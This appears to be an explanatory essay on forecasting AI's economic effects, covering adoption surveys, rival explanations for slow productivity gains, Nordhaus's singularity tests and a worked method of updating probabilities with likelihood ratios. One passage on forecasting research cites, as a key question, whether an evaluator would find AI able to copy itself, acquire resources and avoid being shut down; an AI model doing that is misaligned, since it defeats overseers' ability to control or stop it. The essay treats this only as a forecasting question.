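Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that about 53% of people were using generative AI three years after it reached the mass market, a faster uptake than that of personal computers or the internet. It also estimates that American consumers gain $172 billion a year from generative AI beyond what they pay for it, a kind of benefit that national accounts mostly leave out. But uptake is very uneven. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated that fewer than 10% of people used AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

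Use at work is shallower. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they used it daily. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reported Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI. Gallup counts employees, including those who use AI without their employer's involvement, while the Census Bureau counts businesses and treats a firm that uses AI for one small job the same as a firm that depends on it.

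Profits have changed even less. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. This figure can stay flat while gains grow, because a company whose gain rises from 1% of profit to 10% was already counted in the 37%. It also depends on what managers believe AI contributed, which they can rarely measure.

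US productivity, which grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, is the broadest measure and the slowest to respond. Even popular tools can have little effect on it. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, cite an estimate that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of all work hours. If AI made people 25% more productive in those hours, total productivity would get a one-time increase of roughly 0.1% to 0.9%, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide.

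Economic growth has been faster, at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, but part of that growth came from companies building data centres. That spending shows how much investors expect from AI and would raise output for a while even if nobody found a use for the computers.

### Why the measures disagree

One explanation is that AI's abilities improve together and practical use follows later. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested this on more than 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from the US government's catalogue of what jobs involve. Over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers showed mostly broad, continuous improvement in AI's performance, with little sign of abrupt jumps on narrow groups of tasks. Epoch AI's indices also show fairly similar progress in two technical fields. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software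 engineering*, gives the model 170 points for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. If the two scales are comparable, the gap equals only about five months of progress at the recent rate of 15 points a year.

If this explanation is right, AI should reach an employee's standard on several of Epoch AI's tasks in 2027, and the share of companies reporting higher profits should start to grow. The evidence against it comes mainly from kinds of work that Mertens and colleagues didn't study. They included only tasks that a language model could plausibly do with text, which leaves out many of its worst weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues call AI's capabilities "jagged" because models that could answer expert-level science questions still struggled to count objects in a picture.

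A second view is that AI advances fastest where a computer can check the results. Ryan Greenblatt makes this case in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). During training, a company can use automatic checks to reward the model. After training, the model can write its own tests and correct its work until it passes them. Greenblatt estimated that the 50% time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas was around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, when he had expected it to be four times as long. Taste and judgement were improving considerably more slowly.

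Greenblatt also tested AI on tasks whose results were easy to check. On two huge software projects, it did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On a hard AI research problem, it made no more than about a week of progress because it was poor at finding and choosing ideas. Automatic checking therefore seems to help most when many small corrections add up to a solution.

The Remote Labor Index is the main evidence against a strict version of this view. A computer can't reliably tell whether a client would accept an animation, yet the automation rate rose from about 4% to 41% in nine months. Lambert wrote in *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026) that it was unclear which tasks models would master that year outside code and command-line computer use. Freelance projects of many kinds turned out to be part of the answer. A defender of the view can reply that the AI critic provides a rough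 check, and that design work often involves writing code. But anyone who expected progress only on tasks with automatic tests would have badly underestimated the November score.

The third explanation is that the delay comes from outside the technology. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which transformed society. After a new method is invented, companies still have to turn it into products, and organizations have to change how they work and satisfy regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to take decades because each of these steps can only happen so fast.

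Narayanan and Kapoor have recently accepted that AI's abilities are growing rapidly. Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, quotes Narayanan as saying that AI will do any task that people can specify precisely enough. He expects people to keep the work that nobody has specified, including deciding what to do next. When Google announced that its agents had built an operating system for $916, Kapoor and Narayanan criticised the company in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* for not releasing the code or the very long prompt. But they also counted the project as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. They have helped write a paper, described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), that proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

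Flat profits and ordinary productivity growth fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account. Individuals' rapid adoption of AI and the growth in AI companies' revenue fit it less well, although the small share of work hours that involve AI partly answers this objection. Benchmark results hardly test the account. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) warns that readers who moved towards the account because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it. An impressive model would be equally weak evidence against the account.

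In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends this account "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance from AI that improves itself. METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic could be an early sign of one. Narayanan takes self-improvement seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. A forecaster who accepts this argument should therefore expect businesses to change gradually even if AI research accelerates sharply in 2027.

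| Measure in 2027 | If abilities rise together and use lags | If checkable work pulls ahead | If institutions set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large software tasks with automatic tests | Rises | Rises fastest | Little implication |
| Remote Labor Index | Rises in most categories | Rises mainly where code can do the work | Little implication |
| Epoch AI's open-ended tasks | AI meets the standard on several | AI meets it on few | Little implication |
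| Share of companies reporting a profit from AI | Starts to climb | Climbs mostly in software | Changes slowly |
| US productivity growth | May start to rise | Little change | Little change |

The explanations can all be partly true. Large gains on software are likely under every one of them, so those gains won't help a forecaster choose between them. Results on Epoch AI's open-ended tasks and the share of companies that profit from AI are more useful for that.

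### Looking for a singularity in economic data

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus devised tests for whether economic growth is heading towards a singularity. They cover two routes to explosive growth. On the demand side, people would have to spend a growing share of their money on information goods as these get cheaper. Otherwise, spending shifts towards things that improve slowly, such as haircuts and nursing, which hold back overall growth. On the supply side, machines would have to replace labour easily enough that they produce income to buy more machines, which replace more labour. Capital's share of income would then rise towards 100%, and productivity and wages would grow faster and faster.

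Most of the tests were negative. Productivity growth wasn't accelerating, and spending wasn't generally shifting towards the goods whose prices fell fastest. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were both rising, but so slowly that a singularity would still be about a century away if those trends continued.

Current data are similar, though the fall in labor's share of income is worth watching. Productivity growth of 2.1% is not an acceleration. But International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026) that employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, which puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The rest doesn't all go to capital, since it includes taxes on production and the income of the self-employed,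 and labor's share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Even if labor's share fell by half a percentage point every year, it would take about 60 years to reach 20%.

A negative result on Nordhaus's tests is weak evidence about what AI will be able to do next year. This year's productivity depends on tools that firms bought and learned to use some time ago, and a model released in December can't have affected it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that an automated coder will arrive by the end of 2028. If one will arrive by then, she might expect the tests to still be negative in 2026 with 95% probability, and if not, with 98% probability. A negative result in 2026 would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.97 and lower her estimate from 40% to 39%.

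The tests are no more reassuring about misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organizations to adopt AI, which is slow. An agency preparing for AI-assisted hacking should follow tests of hacking ability and ignore productivity figures.

### Combining mixed evidence

A forecaster can turn a mixed record into a new probability in five steps.

1. Split the timeline claim into the things that must happen for it to come true.
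2. For each one, look for observations that people with rival explanations would have predicted differently.
3. Estimate a likelihood ratio for each observation.
4. Treat results that share a cause as a single observation.
5. Revise the forecast for each near-term capability separately, from the evidence closest to it.

Suppose a forecaster said in late 2025 that there was a 40% chance AI would be able to do almost all remote work by the end of 2031. For the claim to come true, AI has to be able to complete long projects, produce work whose quality only people can judge, and meet an employer's standard in a messy setting. The claim is about ability, so it could come true even if businesses don't adopt AI. But AI companies probably need growing revenue to pay for the research, so weak demand would count slightly against the claim.

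The probabilities below are illustrative. The last column shows her estimate after she has taken each observation into account.

| Observation by late 2026 | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons kept doubling in about four months or less | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 44% |
| The Remote Labor Index rose to about 40% | 30% | 15% | 2 | 62% |
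| No model met Epoch AI's standard for employees | 56% | 80% | 0.7 | 53% |
| Company profits and national productivity barely changed | 72% | 80% | 0.9 | 50% |

The four ratios multiply to 1.51, which raises her odds from 0.67 to 1.01, or a probability of about 50%. The time horizons change her odds only a little, because most people who doubt the claim expected software skills to keep improving. The freelance results change them most, because they surprised nearly everyone and concern work that computers can't grade. The economic figures are almost irrelevant to a claim about ability.

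The order of the observations doesn't affect the answer as long as she estimates each one's probability given the observations above it. For example, Epoch AI's result is somewhat more surprising to someone who already knows how well Fable 5.2 did on freelance projects, so the 56% and 80% should be her probabilities given that knowledge.

The easiest serious mistake here is to count one improvement several times. Anthropic's table shows Fable 5.2 ahead of Fable 5.1 on every benchmark with scores for both models. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, the score rose from 31.4% to 51.4%, and on a test of scientific research it rose from 52.6% to 74.6%. If the forecaster treated one of these gains as unrelated to the freelance results and gave it a ratio of 2, her estimate would rise from 50% to 67%. Four such gains would raise it to 94%. But a better model will do better on most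 tests, so once she knows the freelance results, the other gains are close to what she should expect. If she thinks that, given what she already knew, the AutomationBench gain had a 90% chance if the claim is true and an 85% chance if it is false, the ratio is only 1.06 and her estimate rises by about one point.

Sceptics can make the same mistake. Epoch AI published disappointing results in both October and November, from mostly the same tasks. Applying the ratio of 0.7 twice would take her from 50% back down to 41%. The surveys of businesses, employees and profits also overlap, because a firm that hasn't adopted AI can't profit from it.

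Her probability for the claim rose by only ten points, which doesn't reflect most of what she has learned. Some of her forecasts for 2027 should change much more. In log-odds, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose by 3.3 in 13 months. Another 13 months at that pace would bring it to about 95% by the end of 2027, and half the pace would bring it to 79%. Extending the trend from October 2025 to July 2026 would have given a forecast of about 31% for November, so Fable 5.2's higher score alone is a reason to raise her forecast. Her forecast for the share of businesses that use AI should hardly move, since that share has been rising gradually throughout.

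Greenblatt's revision in the spring was uneven in this way. He nearly doubled his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, from 15% to a little under 30%, which implies a likelihood ratio of slightly more than two. His forecast for easily checked software tasks changed far more. He came to expect a time horizon of years to decades at 50% reliability by the end of 2026, but only hours or days at 90% reliability. Someone who read only that his timelines had shortened would not have known which near-term forecasts to change.

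### The shortage of informative questions

The second step of the procedure is the hardest, because few questions about the near term separate people who disagree about the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for such questions systematically, though for disagreements about the risk of human extinction from AI, not about dates. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), it interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their minds, and drew up 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the risk by 2100 both if an event happened and if it didn't. Questions from the interviews that would resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites.

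*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The median worried participant gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. The participants spent weeks searching for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring their views closer. The best question was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to close only about a twentieth of the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

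Many dramatic questions are uninformative because the event is so unlikely. Suppose a forecaster puts a timeline claim at 40% and would go up to 80% after some spectacular result that has a 5% chance of happening next year. If it doesn't happen, she should go down to about 38%. Her expected change is

0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 2.1 = 4 percentage points

A duller question with even odds, whose answer would move her to 50% or 30%, has an expected change of ten points. One such question could be whether, by the end of 2027, AI will meet Epoch AI's employee standard on at least half of Epoch AI's current tasks, if Epoch AI keeps counting the tasks it has already handed over.
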